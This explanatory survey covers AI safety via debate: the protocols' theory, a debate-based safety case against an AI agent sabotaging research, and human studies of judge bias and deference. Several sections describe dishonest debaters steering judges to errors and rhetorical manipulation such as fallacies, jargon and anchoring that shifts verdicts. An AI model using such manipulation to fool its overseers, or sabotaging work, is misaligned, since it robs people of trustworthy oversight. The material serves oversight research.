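*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other picks a step to dispute, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs. The paper leaves open how much the judge would have to read if some steps were questions of human values.

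This efficiency also makes each human mistake more costly. The whole verdict rests on one small check, and a debater chooses which one.

### Judges who vary

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an oracle whose answers can vary at random, which is more realistic than assuming fixed answers. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs much less.

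In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges this estimate, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them find a clear flaw. The number of ratings needed doesn't grow with the length of the review.

The guarantee requires that M isn't too sensitive to the raters' answers. If the probability of each rater answer changes by at most δ on every question, the probability of M's final answer has to change by less than K × δ, for some fixed number K. The number of ratings is constant for a given K and grows with K². With K = 1, the published protocol uses about 20 million ratings to settle one challenged step. A computer-checked version of the proof has different constants.

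The same condition gives some protection against bias. If M would be right at least two-thirds of the time with unbiased raters, it stays right more than half the time as long as the bias shifts the raters' probabilities by at most 1/(6K) on any question. This limit is about 17 percentage points for K = 1, but less than 2 points for K = 10. Because the limit applies to every question, the condition gives no protection if a bias takes raters from 90% right to 10% right on even one.

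The protocol also tests Alice's claims about how raters judge the study, and those judgments may differ from the facts. If 75% of raters see a flaw that isn't there, Alice wins by predicting that they will. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debate could still work if the oracle answered some questions wrongly, and they distinguish errors on a random set of questions from errors on an arbitrary set of limited size.

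### Why a low error rate is not enough

As an illustration, suppose people get each leaf wrong 1% of the time, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 100 leaves. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of these leaves is wrong is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 2,000 to bring this chance down to 5%.

A wrong leaf helps the liar only if the error favours the false side and the liar can find it. The calculation leaves out both conditions, as well as the opponent's moves, which can make the liar's task much harder.

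To include the opponent, suppose the liar can choose among 100 arguments for a false claim, and the opponent then chooses which step the judge examines. If each argument contains one false step, the opponent can do no better than point to it. The liar wins if the judge would accept the false step in at least one argument, which again has a 63% chance.

If each argument contains three false steps, the opponent can pick whichever one the judge would reject, so the liar needs an argument in which the judge would accept all three. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the 100 arguments include one is only about 0.01%. But if the three false steps in an argument all depend on the same misconception, a judge who accepts one will accept the others, and the chance returns to 63%.

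An opponent therefore protects well against scattered errors but poorly against errors with a common cause, such as a cognitive bias.

### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

Geoffrey Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a protocol for errors that may have a common cause. It assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob also chooses a rule that flags at most a fraction ε of all questions. If the debate reaches a flagged question, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

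If both debaters have unlimited computing power, then in equilibrium Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that holds despite errors on any ε-fraction of questions.

Suppose Alice defends a false statement and a biased judge's errors would help her. Bob can flag exactly the questions the judge would get wrong and supply the right answers, so the debate proceeds as it would with a perfect judge. This works however closely related the errors are, as long as there are few enough of them.

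The drawback is that Alice loses some debates in which her statement is true. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's case rests on a single measurement, Bob overrules it and wins, even if the measurement was right. If her case rests on the majority of 25 measurements that all agree, he would have to overrule 13, so she wins.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai gave an example where this drawback seems very serious. Suppose the oracle can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of all possible answers are relevant to this program, so Bob can overrule them all. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Debates about narrow subjects could have the same problem. With a million equally likely questions and ε at 0.1%, Bob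 could overrule every answer on any subject that accounts for 1,000 questions or fewer.

### Which questions the error rate covers

An error rate means little unless we know which questions it covers. Irving considers two possibilities, the natural distribution of questions that people ordinarily receive and the induced distribution of questions at the leaves that trained debaters reach.

Judges' error rate on ordinary questions can be very different from their error rate in debates. People might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but if debaters trained to win learn to steer half their debates to that 1%, the judge would be wrong in about half of all debates, even though the assumption about ordinary questions was correct. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* also predicts that AI agents will make different mistakes from people. This is another reason to expect a gap, since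 reviewers' success at checking human work would then be a poor guide to how well they check AI work.

Developers can always observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. For both distributions, they are still assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε. The induced distribution also changes when the debaters learn new strategies, so a measurement made early in training may not hold later.

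A second difficulty is that Bob's rule must cover every possible question, so it is far too large to write down. Irving suggests replacing it with a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff. The developers save Bob's state after he sees the original question. Whenever they need to know whether a question is flagged, they restore Cliff from the snapshot and ask him. Cliff remembers nothing from earlier queries, so he can't adjust his rule as the debate goes on. The developers also ask him about a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't flag too many. In a sample of 300, Cliff would flag about three questions if he kept to a 1% limit and about fifteen if he flagged 5%.

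This version requires Cliff to work out a great deal before he knows which way the debate will go. Irving considered building Cliff's rule up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but different branches can lead to the same question, so it isn't clear how to divide the permitted fraction among them. Debaters with limited computing power can also only account for sets of errors that have a short description. This may matter less for cognitive biases than for scattered mistakes, because a bias often has a short description, such as "questions where the true answer contradicts a popular belief".

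Wei Dai also asked how anyone could set ε, since many of the questions have no known answer to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would provide some evidence about ε if developers also knew the distribution of questions. This method would miss any bias that the expert teams share with everyone else. Irving also suggested raising ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lowering it slightly, but admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the highest error rate at which the system can still make progress, which may be lower than the rate at which people actually err.

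### Flaws that nobody can find

An honest debater can lose a recursive debate even if the judge makes no mistakes. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere, but neither can find it with a feasible amount of computing. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments with human debaters.

In her example, a number is the product of two very large primes, and the dishonest debater claims that it is prime. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that this is false, but finding the factors could take too long. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent has to challenge one range, which the dishonest debater then divides into ten as well. An opponent who can only guess will almost certainly end up at a leaf where the dishonest debater's claim is true, so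 the judge correctly accepts that claim and the dishonest debater wins.

The doubly-efficient protocol avoids this problem by requiring a complete argument that a person could check in full. In the software example, the first system would have to document how and why every part of its code works. This gives up much of the advantage of recursion, which lets debaters expand only the parts they disagree about.

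### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each subclaim is. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. In each round, she gains if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a person answers the remaining question, and Alice's reward is

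± (person's answer − Bob's probability)

where the answer counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. The sign is plus if Alice said Bob was too low and minus if she said he was too high. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time, so obfuscation earns her nothing on average.

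Bob can use the same estimates against an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true and her conclusion needs all of them, he can claim that exactly one is false without saying which. His estimate for each subclaim is then off by only 10 percentage points, yet his estimates imply that her true conclusion is certainly false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × e. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. The claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds of them did, has ρ = 4, because errors in a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version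 corrects this.

If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average in a debate with d levels of subclaims, whatever Bob does. Bob has a strategy that lowers her average reward roughly in proportion to how often she answers incorrectly. This strategy works even when her argument is unstable, so instability can make the protocol reject true answers but doesn't make it reward false ones.

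These rewards produce a leader-follower equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob plays his best response. Under the stated assumptions, Alice answers almost all questions correctly in every such equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that training resembles this order of play. With ρ = 4 and three levels, getting a useful training signal takes on the order of 64 debates. With ten subclaims at each level, an opponent who guessed where to look would need about 1,000. But the bound on Bob's computing grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, by a factor of about a billion for ten, so Alice has to use few subclaims at each step.

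The theorem assumes that the judge's answer in the last round is correct. Suppose the final claim is false but 80% of judges would accept it. If Bob correctly puts its probability at 0% and Alice says that is too low, he loses 0.8 on average. He does better to say 80%, which predicts the judges but is wrong about the claim. Prover-estimator debate therefore helps when the debaters are uncertain about a final claim, but not when the judge is wrong about it.

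Stability limits how far human errors spread, but the limit can be loose. If people get each leaf wrong at most 1% of the time and ρ is 4, the error can reach 4% one level up, 16% two levels up and 64% three levels up. These upper bounds hold even if the errors have a common cause. They don't apply if a bias makes people wrong about a particular leaf every time, because that violates the 1% assumption.

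More recent theory comes closer to allowing such errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* cites 2026 work on interactive proofs for computations that still give the right result after an adversary corrupts a small fraction of the oracle's answers. The fraction is measured over the queries the computation makes, so the theory doesn't need a separate natural distribution. Applying it to human judges still requires showing that their errors stay below that fraction.

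### Human input in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The case would have to show that debate training reached an approximate equilibrium, that the agent is rarely wrong in that equilibrium, that its error rate stays low during use, and that a few errors can't cause a disaster. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

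Human bias threatens the second claim. A model would stand in for the human judges in most debates, so Buhl and colleagues divide the requirement of good human input into two parts. The first limits people's systematic errors, and the second limits the model's systematic errors in imitating people. A model that imitated its judges perfectly would satisfy the second part but reproduce all their biases.

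Part of their plan is to debate each finished research paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. This guards against a judge's random mistakes, but a flaw that the judge misses because of a bias can get through every debate.

Accurate answers at the leaves may not be enough either. A debater could define a term one way in one subclaim and another way in the next, so that each subclaim is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. A person who sees only one leaf can't notice this. Cross-examination can expose the change in definition by questioning separate copies of the debater, which have to give consistent answers, but prover-estimator debate has no such check.

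Buhl and colleagues limit their case to research questions that don't involve value judgements, where they expect less emotional and moral bias but still expect cognitive biases and reasoning failures. They suggest better tools for judges, more careful selection of judges, and rules that let debaters block the kinds of claims people often get wrong. To measure the remaining error, they propose trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematical ones. Judges who do well in these trials may do worse on questions that nobody can check, and tests for known biases would miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues also don't know how low the systematic error would have to be.

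## Experiments that add rhetorical manipulation to debates

In the models so far, the size of a judge's bias is an assumption. Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University measured one for *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had language models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories, then rewrote one debater's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They sometimes rewrote the speeches accusing the true culprit and sometimes those accusing an innocent suspect, so the experiment can test both whether a bias moves verdicts and whether it helps the false side more than the true one.

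### Four ways to tilt an argument

The stories are short mysteries with published solutions. For the false side, Liu and colleagues chose the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery most suspected. The judges saw only a six-turn debate, not the story. Each side first recounted the facts that favoured it, then accused its suspect, then answered the other side's accusation. Debaters could interpret the facts but not invent any, and they couldn't introduce new evidence in the last two turns.

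The manipulations changed only the accusations and rebuttals:

- Anchoring: the debater treats one fact from its opening as the starting point for the whole case and keeps returning to it.
- Fallacies: the debater relies on one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two explanations.
- Jargon: the debater restates ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
- Verbosity: the debater adds a second reason, with its own facts and explanation.

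Each story had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones (four manipulations, two sides and two versions of each), for a total of 68 debates. Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias because it is difficult to trigger through text alone. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studies this bias with judges who already hold a view on the question.

Liu and colleagues recruited the judges from an online platform. Each judge read one debate, chose a side and could earn a small bonus for picking the true culprit. Of the 400 people who finished, the researchers excluded two who failed a question about the story and 29 who read faster than 400 words per minute, leaving 369.

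### How far the verdicts moved

Liu and colleagues registered their main hypothesis in advance: that manipulation would shift verdicts towards the side using it. They tested it with a logistic regression, which models the log-odds that a judge picks side A, the first speaker:

log-odds of choosing A = α + βX

X is 1 if side A is manipulated, −1 if side B is manipulated and 0 in a plain debate. The estimated β was 0.37, which corresponds to an average shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002).

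The estimates for the separate manipulations are similar but much less certain, because only 72 to 76 judges saw each one.

| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of the four effects is statistically significant alone, and there is no evidence that they differ from one another. The experiment therefore supports a general effect of manipulative rhetoric, but it can't show that any particular technique, such as jargon, works.

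Liu and colleagues departed from the registered plan by adding the limit on reading speed, reporting percentage points instead of odds ratios, and dropping a comparison between human and AI judges. They did not change the main hypothesis.

The regression assumes that manipulation gives either speaker the same boost in log-odds, but the raw figures don't show equal boosts. Judges picked the first speaker in 71% of plain debates, 67% of debates where the first speaker was manipulative and 50% of those where the second speaker was. The 8.6 points are half the gap between 67% and 50%. Compared with plain debates, the first speaker's win rate was 4 points lower when that speaker was manipulative, while the second speaker's was 21 points higher. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so chance could explain much of this difference.

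### Judges rarely noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed biased arguing. They reported it in 55% of manipulated debates, but also in 49% of plain ones. Only 30% of judges in manipulated debates correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% also named the type of manipulation. Verbosity was the easiest to identify, at 21%.

The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulative side had picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. This could mean that noticing a manipulation helps people resist it, but the judges answered the questions after giving their verdicts, and a judge who has already rejected a side may be more inclined to call it biased.

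The judges who correctly identified the manipulative side were also no more accurate about the culprit (52% against 51%). This is unsurprising because the manipulative side told the truth in about half the debates, so a judge who distrusts manipulative speakers will reject some true accusations along with the false ones.

Experience didn't clearly protect judges from manipulation either. Judges who said they knew the manipulation in their debate followed it as often as those who didn't, and judges who knew detective stories well were right less often than those who didn't (42% versus 58%). Even judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

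### What the 8.6 points measure

Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tried them on six language models acting as judges. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model switched towards the manipulated side and none switched away, and otherwise generated a new version. They therefore measured the 8.6 points using only manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and an arbitrary speech full of jargon might have less effect.

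In the screening results, manipulation had a larger effect on the AI judges than it had on the human judges. By this reference's own count, the AI judges identified the culprit in 54% of their verdicts on plain debates, 78% when the true side was manipulative and 28% when the false side was. The average shift was about 25 points, three times the human figure. Part of the difference comes from selection, because the same verdicts were used to choose which debates to keep. If some of the difference is real, a debater trained against an AI stand-in for human judges would have a stronger incentive to manipulate than one trained against the humans.

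This kind of selection also resembles a weak form of training, because both keep whatever persuades the judge. A debater that trained longer or adapted its rhetoric to each judge might find more effective manipulations than these.

In one respect, the design makes manipulation look more effective than it might be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, so no opponent pointed out a fallacy, translated the jargon or objected to the emphasis on one fact. Such rebuttals are debate's main safeguard against these flaws.

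A separate problem is that the longer speech in the verbosity condition contained an additional reason and more facts, so a judge who moved towards it may have been responding to evidence. Calling that shift a bias requires showing that judges gave the extra material more weight than it deserved. The other three manipulations kept the same facts and mostly changed how the debater presented them. They fit a concern in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that a protocol can verify the right claim while a debater steers how the judge interprets the evidence.

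The experiment also used only four stories. For each story, the first speaker was manipulated in as many debates as the second, so differences in difficulty between stories can't explain the main effect. But results from 369 judges and four detective stories provide little evidence about how much the effect would vary in scientific or technical debates, and Liu and colleagues name scientific discourse as a setting where it may differ.

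### Who speaks first

Judges were accurate 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In plain debates, the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%. This is the opposite of the last-mover advantage in Kovařík and Carey's feature debate.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the true side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two. They say this design separates speaking order from truth, but it compares different stories, and the two in which the true side spoke first may have been easier to judge. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% for those two stories, and 51% and 29% for the other two.

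Two other sets of figures give a rough check on whether the stories where the true side spoke first were easier. Readers of the website that published the mysteries voted on each suspect's guilt. Among guilty votes for either the culprit or the rival, the culprit received 84% and 53% in the two stories where the true side later spoke first, and 58% and 86% in the other two. AI judges identified the culprit in 5 of 12 verdicts on plain debates about the first pair and 8 of 12 about the second. Neither comparison suggests that the first pair was easier, so the first-speaker advantage could be real. But the website's readers had the whole story, and AI judges may have order effects of their own. Running the same debates with the order reversed would show whether speaking first helps.

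If the advantage is real, it needn't contradict the theory. The last speaker in feature debate gains by revealing a fact that the opponent has no turn to answer. Liu and colleagues allowed no new evidence in the rebuttals, and their debaters answered a fixed outline of the opposing case instead of what the opponent had said. This removed most of the benefit of speaking last, while the first speaker could still shape how the judge understood the case.

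An experiment that left those benefits in place found an advantage for the second speaker. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four language models debate moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. In the sequential version, the second debater read the first one's argument before replying in each round and had the last word. The second debater won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models. The judge was an AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because the questions had no correct answers, the result shows that speaking order affected verdicts, but not whether it affected accuracy.

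*When Order Matters* (2026) reports a first-speaker advantage in a different arrangement, where several AI models take turns, influence one another, and decide the answer by majority, without a separate judge. When a strong model spoke before two weaker ones instead of after them, it had more influence on the group's answer, and the group was more accurate.

Which speaker an order effect favours therefore seems to depend on what the later speaker can see and add. Randomising the order keeps the effect from favouring either side on average, but it doesn't restore the lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues' judges were right only about 52% of the time, averaged over the two orders.

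### A game in which both sides can manipulate

In every manipulated debate in the experiment, only one debater used manipulation. In training, both debaters would receive the same kind of reward, so both could learn to manipulate. The following game, created for this reference, illustrates what might happen if they did.

Suppose one debater argues for the true answer and the other for a false one, and the true side wins 60% of debates without manipulation. Manipulation adds 8.6 percentage points to the chances of whichever side uses it, and the effects cancel if both do. The table shows the true side's chance of winning.

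| | False side argues plainly | False side manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| True side argues plainly | 60% | 51.4% |
| True side manipulates | 68.6% | 60% |

Each side gains 8.6 points by manipulating, whatever the other does, so both manipulate in the only equilibrium. The true side then wins 60% of the time, the same as if neither manipulated. The judge's bias therefore changes how the debaters argue without lowering accuracy, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice that both debaters had learned to use fallacies and jargon.

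If only the honest side avoids manipulation, its chance of winning falls to 51.4%. A rule against manipulative rhetoric therefore has to bind both debaters, but most judges in the experiment couldn't tell which side was being manipulative.

When both sides manipulate, accuracy falls below 60% if manipulation helps the false side more than the true side. The pooled estimate averages the two effects, so we can't tell from it whether this happens. If manipulation added 3.2 points for the true side and 14 for the false side, the average would still be 8.6 points, but the true side would win only 49.2% of debates when both manipulated. A debater that could choose its answer would then win more often by arguing for the false one.

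The paper's appendix doesn't report separate effects for the true and false sides, so the figures here are this reference's own calculations from the paper's other tables. Judges were right in about 51% of plain debates, 60% of debates where the true side was manipulative and 43% of those where the false side was. Manipulation therefore helped the true side by about 9 points and the false side by about 8. This is what the game assumes, and gives no sign that the manipulations favoured falsehood.

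However, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two effects is about 26 points in either direction, mainly because so few people judged plain debates. The experiment is therefore too small to rule out a difference of just over 10 points in favour of falsehood, which would be enough to bring the true side below 50% in the game.

It also can't confirm that two manipulations cancel out. Two speeches full of jargon might make the evidence harder for the judge to follow. If judges gave the evidence half its usual weight, a 60% chance of winning would fall to about 55%, even if the jargon favoured neither side. Alternatively, a judge who hears two overblown cases might discount the rhetoric in both. Debates in which both sides manipulate would test this directly.

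The assumed 60% is also higher than the 51% accuracy judges achieved in the experiment's plain debates. Because the true side started with so little advantage, its win rate fell well below half whenever it argued plainly against a manipulator.

Liu and colleagues instructed the debaters to manipulate, and didn't test whether training would lead them to do it unprompted.

### Proposed remedies

Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and each side's answers to counterarguments before they choose a winner. They take the idea from competitive debating, which uses scoring rubrics, and from research on courtrooms, where checklists and similar aids have reduced the differences between judges' decisions. They didn't test it in AI debates, and smaller differences between judges' decisions don't show that a bias the judges share has shrunk.

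They also suggest directing judges' attention to physical evidence. Judges who explained their verdicts mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others. But nearly all the mentions of physical evidence came from two stories. In one, about a stolen necklace, heel marks in a carpet pointed to the thief, and judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, against 25% for the rest. In the other story, those judges did slightly worse than the rest. Across the manipulated debates, judges who relied on physical evidence still sided with the manipulator 69% of the time. Drawing attention to such evidence might therefore improve accuracy in some cases without making judges harder to manipulate. Nobody has yet tested the effect of directing judges to it.

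For people who read AI-generated arguments outside training, Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that labels, general warnings and information about sources aren't enough. They think prompting readers to check the evidence behind each argument is more promising, but this also remains untested in debates like these.

Researchers have tested one other remedy, combining several judges, though not against deliberate manipulation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the accuracy of weighted voting among human judges rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Single judges in the same project improved from 41% to 58%, so much of the gain may come from the debate itself.

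A majority vote would still reduce accuracy wherever judges are usually wrong, as they were when the false side was manipulative. Giving confident judges more weight wouldn't necessarily help. Confident judges were more reliable in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the odds of siding with the manipulator rose by about 19% with each point of confidence.

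## Experiments on judges' prior beliefs and deference to AI

The judges of the detective stories had no opinion about the suspects before the debate began. In practice, judges often have opinions about the subject, and may also have one about how far to trust the AI. Either belief acts like the shifted prior in the log-odds model, but the two may not be equally harmful, because trusting a model that is usually right leads a judge to the truth more often than not.

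### Debates about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. The judges assessed 121 claims, such as whether cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked each claim against scientific papers.

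Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then spent three rounds questioning GPT-4o and answered again. Debate used two copies of the model, and consultancy used one, which defended a verdict picked at random. The AI could cite web pages, including misinformation, but the judges couldn't look anything up. The study collected 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy.

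| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy, by 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, which is why the leads differ. The 4.7-point lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither is the evidence that debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs (p = 0.13).

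The two groups also started out almost equally accurate, so a judge's general views on COVID-19 were a poor predictor of whether they would be wrong on a particular claim. Sorting the sessions by the judge's first answer is a better way to see the effect of a false belief. The table below does this, using counts derived from the paper's published figures.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant believed when arguing for the truth | Consultant believed when arguing for the falsehood | True side wins the debate | False side wins the debate |
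|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 51% | 85% | 15% |
| Wrong | 75% | 81% | 45% | 55% |

Judges who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 45% of the time after debate and 46% of the time after consultancy, averaged over consultants who argued for the truth and for the falsehood. Debate's whole advantage came from judges who started with the right answer, of whom 15% abandoned it after debate and 31% after consultancy. The opposing debater protected judges from false arguments but didn't make them better at correcting their own mistakes.

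Confident mistakes were the hardest to correct. Judges who were wrong with less than 40% confidence changed their minds in 62% of debates, but those who were wrong with at least 70% confidence did so in only 33%. This alone doesn't show that they weighed the evidence unfairly, because an unbiased judge also needs more evidence to abandon a more confident belief.

Judges' first answers also help explain why mainstream judges did poorly in consultancy. When a judge's first answer was right and the consultant argued for the false one, mainstream judges switched to the wrong answer 61% of the time and sceptics 39%. When the judge was wrong and the consultant was right, the two groups accepted the correction at similar rates (78% and 72%). The mainstream judges' problem was therefore that they deferred too much to the AI, and their views on COVID-19 did little to protect them from false claims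 about the disease.

Debate also improved calibration, the match between a judge's confidence and their accuracy. The study measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate lowered the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy raised it from 0.266 to 0.335. Judges who were more than 80% confident were overconfident after both debate and consultancy.

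Part of debate's lead over consultancy may come from the order of the experiment and the selection of judges. All the judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and perhaps more careful. Judges' initial answers were about equally accurate in consultancy and debate, so the selection probably didn't favour people who knew more about the claims.

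The NeurIPS version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds climate change claims to the human study and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10% across the two topics, COVID-19 and climate change. Neither topic tests the kind of planted manipulation used in the detective-story experiment, since the COVID-19 debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence and seldom on emotional appeals.

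### AI judges with human beliefs

In a second study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the human judges with copies of GPT-4o. They gave each copy a persona based on one participant's age, education, politics and other background, and their answers to questions about COVID-19.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
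| Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, without a persona | 70.7% |
| Humans | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

Telling the debaters about the judge did not make the verdicts less accurate. Both sides could tailor their arguments, so any advantage may have cancelled out.

The personas are poor predictors of how the people they imitate will judge. After the same debates, a persona judge and the matching human gave the same verdict 66% of the time. Two judges with 78% and 70% accuracy would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the humans slightly more often, at 68%. To correct for human bias, a developer would need to know which debates would mislead a particular person, and a persona is little help in predicting that.

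The higher accuracy may also come from information about COVID-19 in GPT-4o's training data. An AI judge that can already answer a question can do well without evaluating the arguments, and this advantage would disappear on questions it can't answer.

### Judges who know the AI is usually right

The COVID-19 consultants were right about half the time. By contrast, Recchia and colleagues studied people who knew the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". This setup is closer to ordinary use, where people have good reason to trust a capable model but still need to catch its mistakes.

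The preliminary study recruited 192 people online. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked but couldn't search the internet. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it.

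Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, below the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers. Those who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the study didn't find a significant difference between the two groups' improvements.

An exploratory analysis found that reading both arguments helped participants when the model was wrong, probably because it made them defer less to the model. Participants who read both arguments moved towards the model's answer by an average of 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for the rest. Deferring less can also hurt participants when the model is right. Better judgement would have reduced deference more for wrong answers than for right ones, but the study found no sign of this.

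Weaker deference has little effect on overall accuracy when the model is right 75% of the time. An improvement of 12 points on the questions the model gets wrong raises overall accuracy by only 3 points, and a loss of 4 points on the questions it gets right cancels that gain. Recchia and colleagues saw no such loss. They note that Kenton and colleagues found one in 2024, when weaker language models judged debates in which the stronger model argued for its preferred answer.

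Participants reached the correct answer despite the model's wrong one in 72 conversations. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways. In another 20, the model switched to supporting the correct option. A more capable model, or one trained to stay consistent, might give judges fewer such chances to find the right answer.

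Half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if imitating their questioning made an AI 10 percentage points more accurate. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect, and nobody's method met the target.

### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

In the main study, which gave judges more time and outside evidence, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they gave a probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, gave a second probability, researched online for about 20 minutes, and gave a third. GPT-4 answered 36 of the questions correctly. Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

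The research questions didn't help. The group that received them was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%. Participants earned $17.50 per question, and a second wave of 39 participants could earn another $15 for most questions they got right. In the first wave, the group with research questions did slightly worse (72% against 74%), but in the second wave the groups did not differ significantly.

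In both groups, participants' average confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they researched it, even when the answer was wrong. The bonus in the second wave didn't prevent this. When Recchia and colleagues asked participants to explain their reasoning, several treated a failure to find contrary evidence as proof. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

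Searching for a problem and finding none justifies some extra confidence. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, research exposes 30% of wrong answers, and it never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no problem should raise their confidence to 81%. But people who find a problem should lower theirs to almost zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 57%. A rise in that average suggests that participants gave too much weight to finding nothing, or to pages that supported part of the AI's explanation.

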